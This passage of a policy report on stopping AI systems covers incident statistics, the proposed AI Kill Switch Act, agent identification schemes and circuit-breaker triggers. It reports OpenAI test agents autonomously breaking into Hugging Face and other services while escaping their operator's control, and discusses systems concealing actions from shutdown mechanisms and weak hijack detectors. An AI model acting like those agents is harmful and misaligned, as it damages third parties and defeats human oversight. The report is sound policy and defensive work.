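Perez coded 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms, and kept the 1,213 in which AI was central to the harm. In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Companies chose to stop it in 76 of the other 241, agency orders stopped it in 58, court orders in 41, cutoffs by platforms or cloud providers in 34, and automatic controls inside the system in 32. Regulators and courts therefore made 99 of the 241 stops, but they stopped the system in only 8% of the 1,213 incidents.

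In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, one was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but either nobody had the legal authority to require it or nobody had built the technology for it. Which was missing depended on the type of harm and how autonomous the system was.

| Type of incident | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
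| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| System without autonomy | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| System assisting a person's decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic system | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The faulty purchasing agent belongs in both the economic and the agentic row, which support opposite conclusions. The economic row seems the better fit, because the agentic row is a weak guide to trade. Of its 30 technical gaps, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents. A robot that can't detect a child in its path needs better sensors, whereas a bank or marketplace can already refuse a purchasing agent if it knows which agent to refuse.

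Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, first coded the cases, each without seeing the other's answers. In about 80% of the cases they agreed on what had stopped the system, and in about 60% they agreed on whether a stop was feasible. Perez settled the disagreements using his own judgment and rules he had set beforehand. He also re-examined 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen mostly because they were hard, and changed the coding of five.

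The result also depends on his decision to treat harms from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as cases of missing authority. If he had counted as technical only the cases this rule decided after the models disagreed, the overall share with missing authority would have fallen from 80% to 68%. But both models also cited the rule in explaining 249 of the 506 codings of missing authority, and counting all of those as technical would lower the share to about 41%. The claim that law is the main gap therefore depends heavily on how one classifies deepfakes, which have little to do with trade. The figure for unstopped systems is probably too high as well, because halts that prevent harm are seldom reported.

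### The AI Kill Switch Act

No American law written for AI gives a public authority the power to stop a running system. The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would be the first to do so. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would apply to systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing at US cloud prices. It would cover a company that offers such a system to others as a service and, with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would update these definitions annually.

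Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model's output, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing a system or disabling one of its capabilities. A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident, which means any of the following outside structured testing:

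- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

At $6,000 a minute, the manufacturer's agent would take eleven and a half days to do $100 million of damage. If the same fault struck a hundred firms that rent the model, the damage would reach that amount in less than three hours. But the loss-of-control category has no minimum. Read literally, it could cover the agent that bought $31 worth of eggs without its user's approval. An order would have to be proportionate, so DHS could hardly shut down a model over such a purchase, but the wording gives officials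 wide discretion.

After a covered incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company itself would carry out the order. It would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where practicable and confirm its compliance, which the department would then check. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

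Perez objects that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for switching a system back on. The SEC's suspensions expire automatically, but a DHS order could last until the department lifted it or a court struck it down.

The bill mainly binds the model developer. It places no duties on the principal, the payment provider or the clearinghouse, which could also stop a trading agent. It would cover a marketplace only if the marketplace offered others an agent built on a covered model and earned $500 million from that technology. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) noted that the bill might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, because the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

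On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. PolicyRisk, a bill tracker, lists at least eleven cosponsors by early October, including two Republicans. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair in November, wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends so that he doesn't have to reintroduce it in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will still need the president's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry.

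### Other American proposals

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced S. 5493, a bill to create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, on 23 September 2026. The matching House bill would pause work on advanced models until the new department was fully staffed and had written safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. Models already on sale would apparently keep running, so the pause would not stop trading agents that use them. It could also prevent a developer from retraining a model to remove a fault.

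In 2024, California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, which would have required a shutdown capability and made developers consider whether shutting a model down could disrupt critical infrastructure, but the governor vetoed it. California's later law, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents but gives no official the authority to stop a model. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027. The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary, and Perez found nothing in it about halting a system.

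### Objections to a public switch

Regulators are too slow to be relied on for individual faults. The American aviation authority grounded the 737 MAX two days after China did, and nobody at a federal department will notice a purchasing agent that misbehaves overnight. Regulators can still require faster parties to be ready to act, as EU trading rules do. A public order is more useful when a private holder could act but won't, for example because it is a marketplace that earns a commission on every mistaken order.

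Regulators also know less than the firms they supervise. Perez notes that developers design the tests of their own models, interpret the results and have a financial interest in keeping the models running. EU law now requires deployers to report serious incidents to the provider first. He proposes that they report to the authority and the provider at the same time, and that outside evaluators have an enforceable right to inspect models. A regulator with these powers could have an advantage over private holders of the kill switch, because it could compel competing banks, marketplaces and developers to report what they see.

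The worry that a power to stop AI would be used politically is harder to dismiss after the government forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline without publishing its reasons. But the government did this without any law on stopping AI, so declining to pass one would not prevent a repeat. A statute could at least require reasons and a hearing. Perez proposes emergency orders that name the activity to be stopped, expire unless the authority shows a fresh need, set conditions for resuming, and give those affected prompt review. The AI Kill Switch Act would fall short of Perez's proposal and would give the decision to a member of the president's cabinet. Denton's suggestion of central banks has an advantage because many of them can act without a minister's approval.

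A legal minimum can also discourage or prevent stronger safeguards. A developer that must have four stopping abilities may build only those four and make them no better than the law requires, and a federal minimum could stop states from asking for more. The FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill on AI oversight, would as introduced bar states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast, one of its sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep more protective state laws, and Lieu would reject any bill that stopped states from exceeding federal standards. His own bill would have DHS issue its shutdown rules every year, so the minimum could rise, though the bill would not require it to.

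TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes a more practical concern for firms that depend on a model, which is business continuity. If DHS ordered a shutdown of the model the manufacturer uses, users might get no warning before the outage. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a minimum service running during such an interruption. The manufacturer would have no such duty, but it could keep a list of its suppliers' phone numbers and make sure an employee knows how to order filters.

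## Identifying the agent to be stopped

Whoever orders a halt has to specify what should stop. Attribution means tracing an action to a specific agent and to the party answerable for it. A kill switch holder that can't attribute actions must stop either every agent or none.

Suppose the manufacturer's faulty purchasing agent trades on a marketplace with 5,000 agents, and each agent's owner loses $100 for every hour the marketplace is closed. The agents' orders arrive through a shared connection, so the marketplace can see the burst of orders but can't tell which agent is sending it. Closing the marketplace would cost the owners $500,000 an hour and save the manufacturer $360,000, so it would be better to leave the fault running. If the marketplace could identify the faulty agent, it could stop only that one, at a cost of $100 an hour. Anthropic had a similar problem in June 2026, when it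 couldn't tell foreign users from American ones and withdrew two models from everyone.

Tracing an order back to somebody answerable involves three links:

- From the action to the agent: which running program placed the order?
- From the agent to its operator: who runs that program and can switch it off? This may be the manufacturer or a software company that hosts agents for it.
- From the operator to a legal person: which company or human being can a court order to stop or to pay?

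A marketplace can refuse the orders once it knows which agent sends them. It must also know the operator to ask whether anyone wants 30 orders a minute. A seller seeking compensation needs to know which legal person is responsible. Common identifiers seldom reveal all three. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that an online service's access token identifies a user or a device and is meaningless to other services.

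### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, stopped an attack without knowing who was behind it. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the attack began on 11 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face said that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the entire intrusion. The company had contained it, revoked and replaced the affected credentials and notified law enforcement, but it didn't know which model the agents ran on. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own and that it had been testing them internally. According to Perez, OpenAI traced the attack to its agents four days after Hugging Face had detected and stopped it.

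Hugging Face's investigators determined from more than 17,000 recorded events that they belonged to one campaign. That was enough for the company to shut the agents out of its own systems, but only OpenAI could switch them off, and nobody at Hugging Face knew to call OpenAI. Tom's Hardware reports that the agents seem to have been active on the open internet for several days before anyone stopped them. OpenAI later found that they had also used accounts at four other services, and it has been notifying the owners. Switching the agents off promptly might have protected all of these companies.

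Missing attribution also caused a wrongful halt. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the record of the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. The investigators instead used an open-weight model on Hugging Face's own machines. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it isn't clear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack if they hadn't done so.

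A registry of agents would probably not have shortened the search. An agent presents an ID when the other side would otherwise refuse to deal with it, but an agent that breaks in doesn't need the other side's agreement. The purchasing agent does need sellers and banks to deal with it, so they can insist on knowing whose it is. For agents that escape their operator's control, the operator's own records matter more. The job IDs in OpenAI's Control Room should help the company find a misbehaving research job once somebody notices it.

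### What finance records about each order

Stock exchanges know which member sent each order, but regulators learned from two crises that this wasn't enough. One was the failure of Lehman Brothers in 2008, when banks and regulators struggled to work out which of its many companies owed what to whom. Regulators responded with the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code that a company obtains from an accredited issuer, usually for less than $100 a year. A public database lists the name and address behind each code. Since 2018, investment firms in the EU have not been allowed to trade for a company that should have a code but lacks one. However, the codes don't cover software, private individuals generally can't get one, and many companies fail to renew their records each year.

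EU rules require trading venues to record, for each order, a code for the person or algorithm within the member firm that decided on the trade and another for the person or algorithm that executed it. The firm makes up the codes but must always use the same one for the same algorithm, so a regulator can look up everything a particular algorithm did. But if a broker's client runs the algorithm, the record usually identifies only the client. And if ten firms run the same faulty algorithm, it will appear under ten unrelated codes.

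The other crisis was the American "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. Regulators took nearly five months to publish their explanation. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that tracks every order in US shares and options through brokers and exchanges to its execution or cancellation. Brokers have until 8 a.m. on the next trading day to report. That would have been too late to stop the fault that lost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes, though the database would have helped to explain it.

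The database also cost nearly $250 million a year to run by 2025, several times the early estimates. That July, a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's plan for dividing the cost between exchanges and brokers. Critics objected that the database could expose every investor's trades. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report the names, addresses and years of birth of most individual customers, so a regulator who wants the name behind a trade generally has to ask the broker.

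### An ID for each running agent

Most purchasing agents have no exchange member standing behind them, so researchers and payment companies have proposed attaching identification to the agent itself.

The 2024 proposal by Chan and colleagues gives an ID to each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one session with one user. Two instances of the same model can behave differently because their users gave them different instructions, or because an outsider has hijacked one of them. The ID consists of a unique identifier and attached information, such as safety documentation, past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created this one or that it created. For a malfunctioning agent, the scheme would work as follows:

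1. The agent shows its ID to every service it uses.
2. A service that notices a malfunction blocks that ID and notifies the deployer, the company that runs the agent for its user.
3. The deployer, which may receive reports about the same ID from several services, investigates, shuts the agent down if necessary and tells the user.

If a service only blocked the agent's access token or internet address, the agent could move to another service. If a purchasing agent split 30 orders a minute among four marketplaces, a common ID would also let them add up its orders.

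Anyone who relies on an ID must be able to check that nobody altered it on the way, that its claimed author wrote it, and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. Digital signatures and similar tools could deal with all three. Chan and colleagues leave aside the separate problem of whether the author deserves trust. They also concede that a deployer might not respond when a service reports a malfunction.

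A second proposal, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), adds identity binding, which connects an agent to a person or company much as a license plate connects a car to its driver. It also adds certificates about an agent's properties, such as how much it may do without approval. Certificates can mislead, though. A 2009 study that the paper cites found that websites whose privacy policies were certified by TRUSTe, an American company, were less trustworthy than sites without its seal. Dishonest operators of agents may likewise be the most eager to get certified.

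### What the card networks check

VentureBeat reports that under the Trusted Agent Protocol, Visa vets each agent and gives it a key, which the agent uses to sign its requests to a shop. The shop, or the company that filters its web traffic, looks up the key in Visa's directory and checks it against the registry of approved agents, according to a post on Finextra. Each signature works only once and for a limited time, so nobody can reuse a copied request.

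The shop learns from this that an approved agent sent the request, but not whether the agent is working properly, so a faulty agent's orders would all pass. The key also appears to belong to the product that Visa vetted, which may serve thousands of customers, so refusing the key would stop the agent for all of them. Cancelling one customer's payment token would stop it only for that customer.

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, focuses on what the customer authorized. The customer signs an instruction, and the merchant, the bank and the network can each check the purchase against the part that concerns them. In a dispute, the bank would have evidence of what the customer agreed to, which it now often lacks. But this evidence is less useful when the instruction is vague. An instruction to keep the stockroom full, for example, sets no limit to check purchases against.

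An agent could instead pay with one-time virtual card numbers, each good for a single purchase. A spending limit on each number caps the loss from that purchase, and no registry is needed. But these numbers fit badly with Mastercard's Agent Pay program, which relies on recognizing agents' payments and tracking what each agent buys. To a merchant, 30 orders a minute from one agent would look like single purchases on 30 ordinary cards. The holder of a kill switch would also have little to revoke, because each number has expired by the time anyone becomes suspicious and the agent can request another. Only the company that issues the numbers could stop the agent from getting more.

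On 10 September 2026, Visa, Mastercard and Ant International, a payment company with its own agent protocol, announced that they had begun work on a "Know Your Agent" framework, according to The Straits Times' *Payment firms Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent*. The framework would let networks, wallets and marketplaces recognize each other's trusted agents. dpa-AFX's *Ant International, Mastercard, Visa Collaborate On Interoperable Know-Your-Agent Framework* (2026) lists its three parts: tracing operators across networks, shared certification requirements, and continuous transaction monitoring. Each network will keep its own checks and decisions, so one network's mistaken removal of an agent company won't automatically spread to the others. However, an agent that Visa has dropped for good reason may also keep paying through Mastercard.

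Biometric Update's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* reports that the framework would link each agent to a validated "operator, cardholder, or organization". Since that link could be to the cardholder alone, a bank may know whose money is at risk but not who can switch off the program.

| Scheme | What it can show | Who could withdraw it | What remains open |
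|---|---|---|---|
| Agent IDs | Which running agent acted, and who deploys it | The deployer | When to revoke a certificate, and who vouches for the deployer |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | That an agent Visa approved sent this request | Visa, through its registry | How quickly merchants learn of a removal |
| Verifiable Intent | What the customer authorized | The customer | How a withdrawal reaches a seller that already holds the record |
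| Know Your Agent | Which checked operator, cardholder or organization an agent belongs to | Each network, for itself | Whether a network must tell the others when it removes an agent |

### How identification fails

A stolen credential identifies the wrong party. In 2024 Chan and colleagues warned that an attacker's agent could pose as somebody else's, and that relying too heavily on IDs could lead to accusations against innocent users who lack the means to defend themselves. A competitor might place absurd orders under the manufacturer's ID so that marketplaces suspend it. Single-use signatures prevent anyone from replaying an old request, but a thief with the signing key can sign new requests. The holder of a kill switch should therefore treat an ID as grounds for a short suspension and a phone call, and look for other evidence before taking lasting action.

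One operator can also hold many IDs. In a case that Chan and colleagues cite, US prosecutors accused a man of collecting millions of dollars in royalties by streaming AI-generated music through fake accounts. Tying each ID to a legal person makes it only slightly harder to hold many IDs, because a suspended operator can often register a new company within days.

Agents that create helpers cause a different problem. A deployer can record when one of its agents starts another and attach the parent's ID to the child's. But a user can copy a conversation into a new session by hand, or write a program that combines agents from two deployers, and neither deployer will see the result. Reid and colleagues want separate IDs for helpers and a log of the whole chain, including hand-offs and intermediate results. They also suggest assigning accountability to roles in advance, so it doesn't depend on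 finding one decisive actor afterward. If the manufacturer had agreed to answer for every helper its agent creates, a marketplace that couldn't tell the helpers apart could block them all and leave the manufacturer to find the faulty one.

Some agents will have no ID, because people who run an agent on their own computers have no deployer to issue one. Chan and colleagues' 2024 paper suggests a service that would issue IDs much as Let's Encrypt automatically issues security certificates to websites. That would let honest users keep their access, but dishonest ones could still pose as human shoppers.

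A marketplace can limit the damage from unregistered agents without identifying anyone. In 2025 Chan and colleagues proposed separate channels for agents, which could attract them with faster service and higher limits. In an emergency the marketplace could close the agents' channel while people kept shopping. This would stop more than a single agent but much less than the whole venue. It would miss any agent on the human channel, where the marketplace would have to rely on low order limits.

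### Privacy against broad halts

Registration can harm people whose agents never do anything wrong. Anyone who collects an agent's ID at several marketplaces can follow it from one to the next, as advertisers follow people with cookies. Competitors could learn what a manufacturer is about to produce from its purchases, and a household's purchases could reveal an illness. Chan and colleagues (2024) add that governments could force deployers to name the users of particular systems, and that services might unfairly turn people away because information in their agents' IDs correlates with fraud. Leaked records would also show attackers which agents are worth hijacking.

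Broad halts also harm owners whose agents work properly. In the example of the 5,000 agents, closing the venue costs $500,000 an hour, and these owners bear nearly all of it. A marketplace would notice this loss at once because its own commissions would stop, but its customers would bear the loss of privacy from identification. If it could set the requirements itself, it would probably demand more identification than it needs.

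A marketplace seldom needs a name to stop a faulty agent. It can refuse the agent's orders as long as they all carry the same identifying number. The 2025 paper suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the name behind the number and reveal it only when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. American brokers now do much the same for the Consolidated Audit Trail. For purchasing agents, banks are the natural intermediaries because the law already requires them to check their customers' identity. Using them would avoid creating a new central database that attackers could steal or governments could search.

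Agents could make small purchases without even an ID number. Chan and colleagues (2024) propose concentrating ID requirements on settings such as large financial transactions. But a threshold based on order size could miss an agent like the faulty one, which spent $1.44 million in four hours without placing an order above $200. A daily limit on spending without an ID would have caught it. The bank could enforce that limit, because it sees every charge to the account even when it can't tell which agent made it.

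## Automatic triggers and human judgment

The holder of a kill switch must decide when to stop an agent as well as which one to stop. A trigger is the signal or finding that sets off a halt. Some triggers are fixed rules that software applies automatically, such as suspending any account that places more than 20 orders in an hour. Others depend on a person reviewing the orders and deciding that something is wrong.

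Under a fixed rule, whoever sets the threshold decides what triggers a halt, often long before the emergency. A marketplace that limits every account to 20 orders an hour has in effect decided to stop its largest customers on ordinary days. Anyone who can change the threshold later has the same power. Citigroup had loosened one of its limits on price moves two years before its mistaken sale, so the limit probably stopped less than it could have. When a halt depends on judgment, the person on duty holds the power, but there may be no one on duty.

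### The American rules for pausing share trading

The United States has fixed rules for pausing trading across the whole stock market and in single stocks. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a page on the SEC's website for investors, gives the current numbers.

| Trigger | What stops | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m. | All share trading | 15 minutes |
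| The index falls 13% before 3:25 p.m. | All share trading | 15 minutes |
| The index falls 20% at any time | All share trading | The rest of the day |
| One stock's price reaches the edge of its band and stays there for 15 seconds | That stock | 5 minutes |

A stock's band follows its average price over the previous five minutes. It extends 5%, 10% or 20% on either side of that average, depending on the stock's price and whether it belongs to a major index. For the cheapest shares the limit is 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less. The bands double for many stocks in the last 25 minutes of the day, when prices normally move more.

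Each threshold reflects a choice between the risk of halting trading unnecessarily and the risk of halting it too late. The 7% halt can happen only once a day, according to Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), a law firm's summary. If the market reopens and keeps falling, the next halt comes only when it is down 13%. The exchanges used the market-wide halt on 9 March 2020, and futures trading at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) follows the same halts, according to JD Supra, a legal publisher. Currencies have no such arrangement, so there was no market-wide halt when sterling plunged in 2016.

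### The crash of 6 May 2010

The rule for single stocks grew out of the 2010 flash crash. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 that afternoon. Its algorithm was set to make up 9% of recent trading volume regardless of price, so it sold faster as other traders bought and sold more.

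SEC chair Mary Schapiro told Congress in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* (2010) that by 2:47 p.m. that day the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was 9.16% below the previous day's close. The first threshold for a market-wide halt was then 10%, but even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because after 2:30 p.m. the rule required a fall of at least 20%.

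The automatic pause that did take effect was in the futures market. CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange, reports that the price fell 12.75 points in about half a second, and that the gap between the best offers to buy and sell widened from a quarter of a point to 6.5 points. At 2:45:28 New York time, its system paused trading for five seconds. According to IFM, a futures-industry training provider, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange did not match orders. The market then reopened and rose by more than 40 points.

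The joint report found that selling pressure eased during those five seconds and that buyers came back. This is good evidence that a very short stop can be enough, though a single case can't show that prices would have kept falling without it. The pause covered only futures, and the Dow continued to fall for more than a minute after they reopened. One stock that had opened above $40 traded at a penny.

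Human judgment came in after the market closed, when officials from the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices 60% or more away from the last price at or before 2:40. They cancelled trades in 286 securities. If a stock was at $40 at 2:40, a sale at $15.50 was cancelled, but a sale at $16.50 stood and the seller lost $23.50 a share. Schapiro pointed out that people who had accepted the risk of buying during the collapse could lose from the cancellations. Traders who expect this will be slower to buy in the next crash, when buyers are most needed.

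The pause and the cancellations each depended on a number that somebody chose. CME chose its number in advance, without knowing who would gain from it. The exchange officials chose 60% after the trades were on record, so they could in principle have worked out whose trades each possible threshold would cancel. The London Metal Exchange's suspension of nickel trading in 2022 raised similar complaints. Schapiro said the US exchanges had set their cancellation levels "on a case-by-case basis", and she wanted established rules instead. The SEC later described amendments that tied cancellations more closely to published numerical guidelines.

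She still wanted people to have some role. She thought they could assess an event nobody had planned for, while algorithms follow their code even when the result is absurd, and that people probably would have prevented the penny trades. She therefore suggested pausing individual stocks long enough for traders to think.

### Why most alarms would be false

A stock index either has fallen 7% or hasn't. Detecting a faulty agent is harder, because the detector has to guess, and faults are rare. Suppose that one agent-hour in 10,000 is faulty, and that a detector catches 99% of the faulty hours and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones. In a million agent-hours:

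| | Faulty | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Total hours | 100 | 999,900 |
| Alarm | 99 | 9,999 |
| No alarm | 1 | 989,901 |

Of the 10,098 alarms, 99 are real, or about 1 in 100. In general, if *p* is the share of hours that are faulty, *d* the share of faults the detector catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Catching the remaining 1% of faults would barely change this share. To make half the alarms real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 1 in 10,000.

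Published detectors are much worse than the one in this example. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested programs that check an agent's past actions for signs that an outsider has taken control of it. One detector ranked a hijacked session as more suspicious than a normal one 88% of the time, but when 2% of sessions were hijacked, it raised 12.2 false alarms for every correct one. If one session in 10,000 were hijacked and the detector's error rates stayed the same, it would raise about 2,500 false alarms for every correct one.

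Their other result may matter more for markets, where agents and tools change constantly. A detector was nearly perfect when the researchers trained and tested it on the same collection of sessions, but did no better than chance when they trained it on a different collection. A holder that buys a detector because of its test scores could find within months that it performs much worse than expected.

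*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends setting a detector's threshold by how many alerts the staff can handle. This is sensible, but whoever sets the staffing budget then also decides how many faults the kill switch holder will miss.

In a marketplace with 5,000 agents running around the clock, the detector in the example would raise about 1,200 alarms a day, of which 12 would be real. Spending ten minutes on each alarm would take about 25 people working eight-hour shifts. Staff also tend to stop checking alarms when 99 out of 100 are false.

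An automatic stop of a single agent is justified, even if the alarm is probably false, when the possible loss is very large compared with the cost of a mistaken stop. Suppose again that an hour's stop costs the owner of a sound agent $100. The false alarms then cost owners about $120,000 a day in total, while stopping the manufacturer's faulty agent an hour earlier saves $360,000, so one such catch every three days would cover the cost of the false alarms. If the typical fault were instead an unwanted $31 egg order, stopping 12 of them a day would save only $372. The 1,200 owners whose agents are wrongly stopped each day may still object, since they bear the cost and somebody else benefits.

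A second check helps a great deal if it uses different information. If a second detector were as good as the first and made its mistakes independently, about half of the agents that both flagged would be faulty. But two programs watching the same orders would probably make the same mistakes. If a storm led a firm to order 30 times a minute, both would wrongly flag its agent. Messaging the principal is a better second check, because the principal knows whether it wants the goods.

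The security company Check Point would treat two kinds of fault differently, according to a November 2026 report by ETN, a Finnish electronics news site. It wants software to stop a hijacked agent at once, since no person can react fast enough. When an agent is only pursuing its task too eagerly, which Check Point considers far more common, the company would block the dangerous step and suggest a safe one. In Check Point's own experiments, this prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as without any security. The company sells such products and ran the tests in a research setting, but it is surely right that users will find ways around a system that keeps interrupting useful work.

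### Triggers in a market without a price feed

Even a market with a live price may react too late. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, measured how three language models responded to news, then simulated a stock market full of agents that made the same decisions. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run, because each agent sold everything in a single order and the orders arrived almost together. The American single-stock pause never triggered in 300 runs with a fake headline. An automatic freeze on orders and strict loss limits each prevented the crashes, provided they worked without consulting the model. None of the 15 published trading-agent designs they reviewed described a halt of this kind. Although the market was simulated, the study makes a convincing case that a stop should not depend on the model's judgment, because that judgment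 may be what has failed.

Air filters and translation work have no index to watch, so a marketplace would have to look at quantities and behavior.

| Signal | Suspicious pattern | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Orders from one account | 30 a minute from a firm that usually orders six times a week | A storm is coming |
| Similar orders from unrelated buyers | A hundred firms order the same part within an hour | The shortage is real |
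| Buyers changing sellers together | Thousands leave one seller within minutes | The seller has recalled a product |
| Stock held by one group of agents | A group reserves most of the filters on sale | A distributor is restocking |
| Returns and disputes | Both rise sharply | One batch was defective |

The first signal is probably the most useful for a single faulty agent, and the second and third for a fault in a shared model. Returns are the most reliable evidence that buyers didn't want the goods, but they arrive days too late. Somebody also has to define what is normal for each signal. An exchange can use yesterday's closing price, but a marketplace that compares this week's orders with last week's will raise false alarms every December. An operator can also shift that baseline by increasing its orders gradually.

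### Tiered circuit breakers

If most alarms are false, the first response should do little harm. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, propose circuit breakers with several steps. Working at Google DeepMind, they are mainly concerned that many limited agents could together become far more capable than any one of them. They would run agent markets inside a controlled environment, with these safeguards:

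1. Software watches for signals such as a jump in the number of transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools unusually fast.
2. When a signal passes its threshold, the market raises transaction fees or limits the request rate for particular fast-moving agents, or for one part of the market.
3. If that is not enough, it can pause all non-essential activity.
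4. Any halt automatically sends the anomaly for analysis.
5. Full operation resumes after somebody has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

A rate limit would work much better on the purchasing agent than a fee. A fee of $5 an order might discourage an agent that weighs costs, but the faulty one would pay it and lose another $150 a minute. The full pause needs a list of essential activities, and whoever writes that list decides whether the manufacturer's filters count as essential.

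Like Reid and colleagues, Tomašev and colleagues would hide the exact triggers from traders, and they would also change them over time. This gives whoever sets the thresholds more power, because a halted trader can't check whether it crossed one. Tomašev and colleagues recognize that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture the central controls, and they want several independent bodies with authority to investigate and intervene. Their paper gives no numerical thresholds and reports no tests, so it is closer to a list of parts than a finished design.

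### A short automatic pause, then a person

Under a mixed rule, software pauses an agent or market for a few minutes, and a person then decides whether to extend or lift the pause. The best argument for this rule is that a faulty agent can't keep spending while it waits for review, and a short pause does little harm. A five-minute pause costs the owner of a sound agent about $8, so a day's false alarms in the marketplace with 5,000 agents would cost about $10,000 instead of $120,000.

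The advisory committee to the CFTC and SEC reached a similar view after the 2010 crash. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, it thought the five-second pause had worked well but could be too short if major news broke. A person who reads the news can sometimes tell a sudden shortage of buyers from a real change in an asset's value, which software can't easily do.

One weakness of the mixed rule is that people may be slow to respond. *AllPath* (2026), a paper on a working AI trading agent, reports that changes the agent proposed to its own strategy overnight in practice waited until morning for a person's approval. A pause that ends by itself can also let a faulty agent restart repeatedly. If detection takes five minutes and each pause lasts five minutes, the agent runs half the time and still loses the firm $180,000 an hour. A second alarm soon after the first should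 therefore keep the agent stopped until a person responds.

A pause at one venue may also only move the problem elsewhere. In 2010, when a stock's price moved too far, the New York Stock Exchange switched from automatic trading to a slower auction in which a person looked for more buyers, while other venues continued trading automatically. Schapiro reported disagreement over whether the slowdown had attracted buyers or had sent orders to markets with even fewer of them. The first pauses for single stocks, which FINRA described to Congress that May, avoided this problem by notifying every market at once.

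The mixed rule seems the best option for faults that cost money quickly, provided that the automatic pause only freezes orders and doesn't sell anything. On 6 May, many investors had standing instructions to sell if a price fell too far, and these automatic sales went through at absurd prices and added to the selling.

### Who should authorize a restart

In the FINRA plan, a stock's main exchange restarted trading with an auction after five minutes, and nobody had to explain the price move first. That was wise, because the official explanation of the May 2010 crash took nearly five months. Tomašev and colleagues' rule delays full activity until somebody has classified the anomaly, which could keep a healthy market closed for a long time. For a whole market, a better test is whether enough buyers and sellers have returned for trading to work.

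For a single agent the cause does matter, because a defective agent won't recover with time alone. *AllPath* has a suitable rule. If the trading account loses more than a set share of its peak value, the agent can no longer change its strategy without a person's approval, and only a person can reset the control. Losses never reached that level while the control was active, so nobody knows how well it works.

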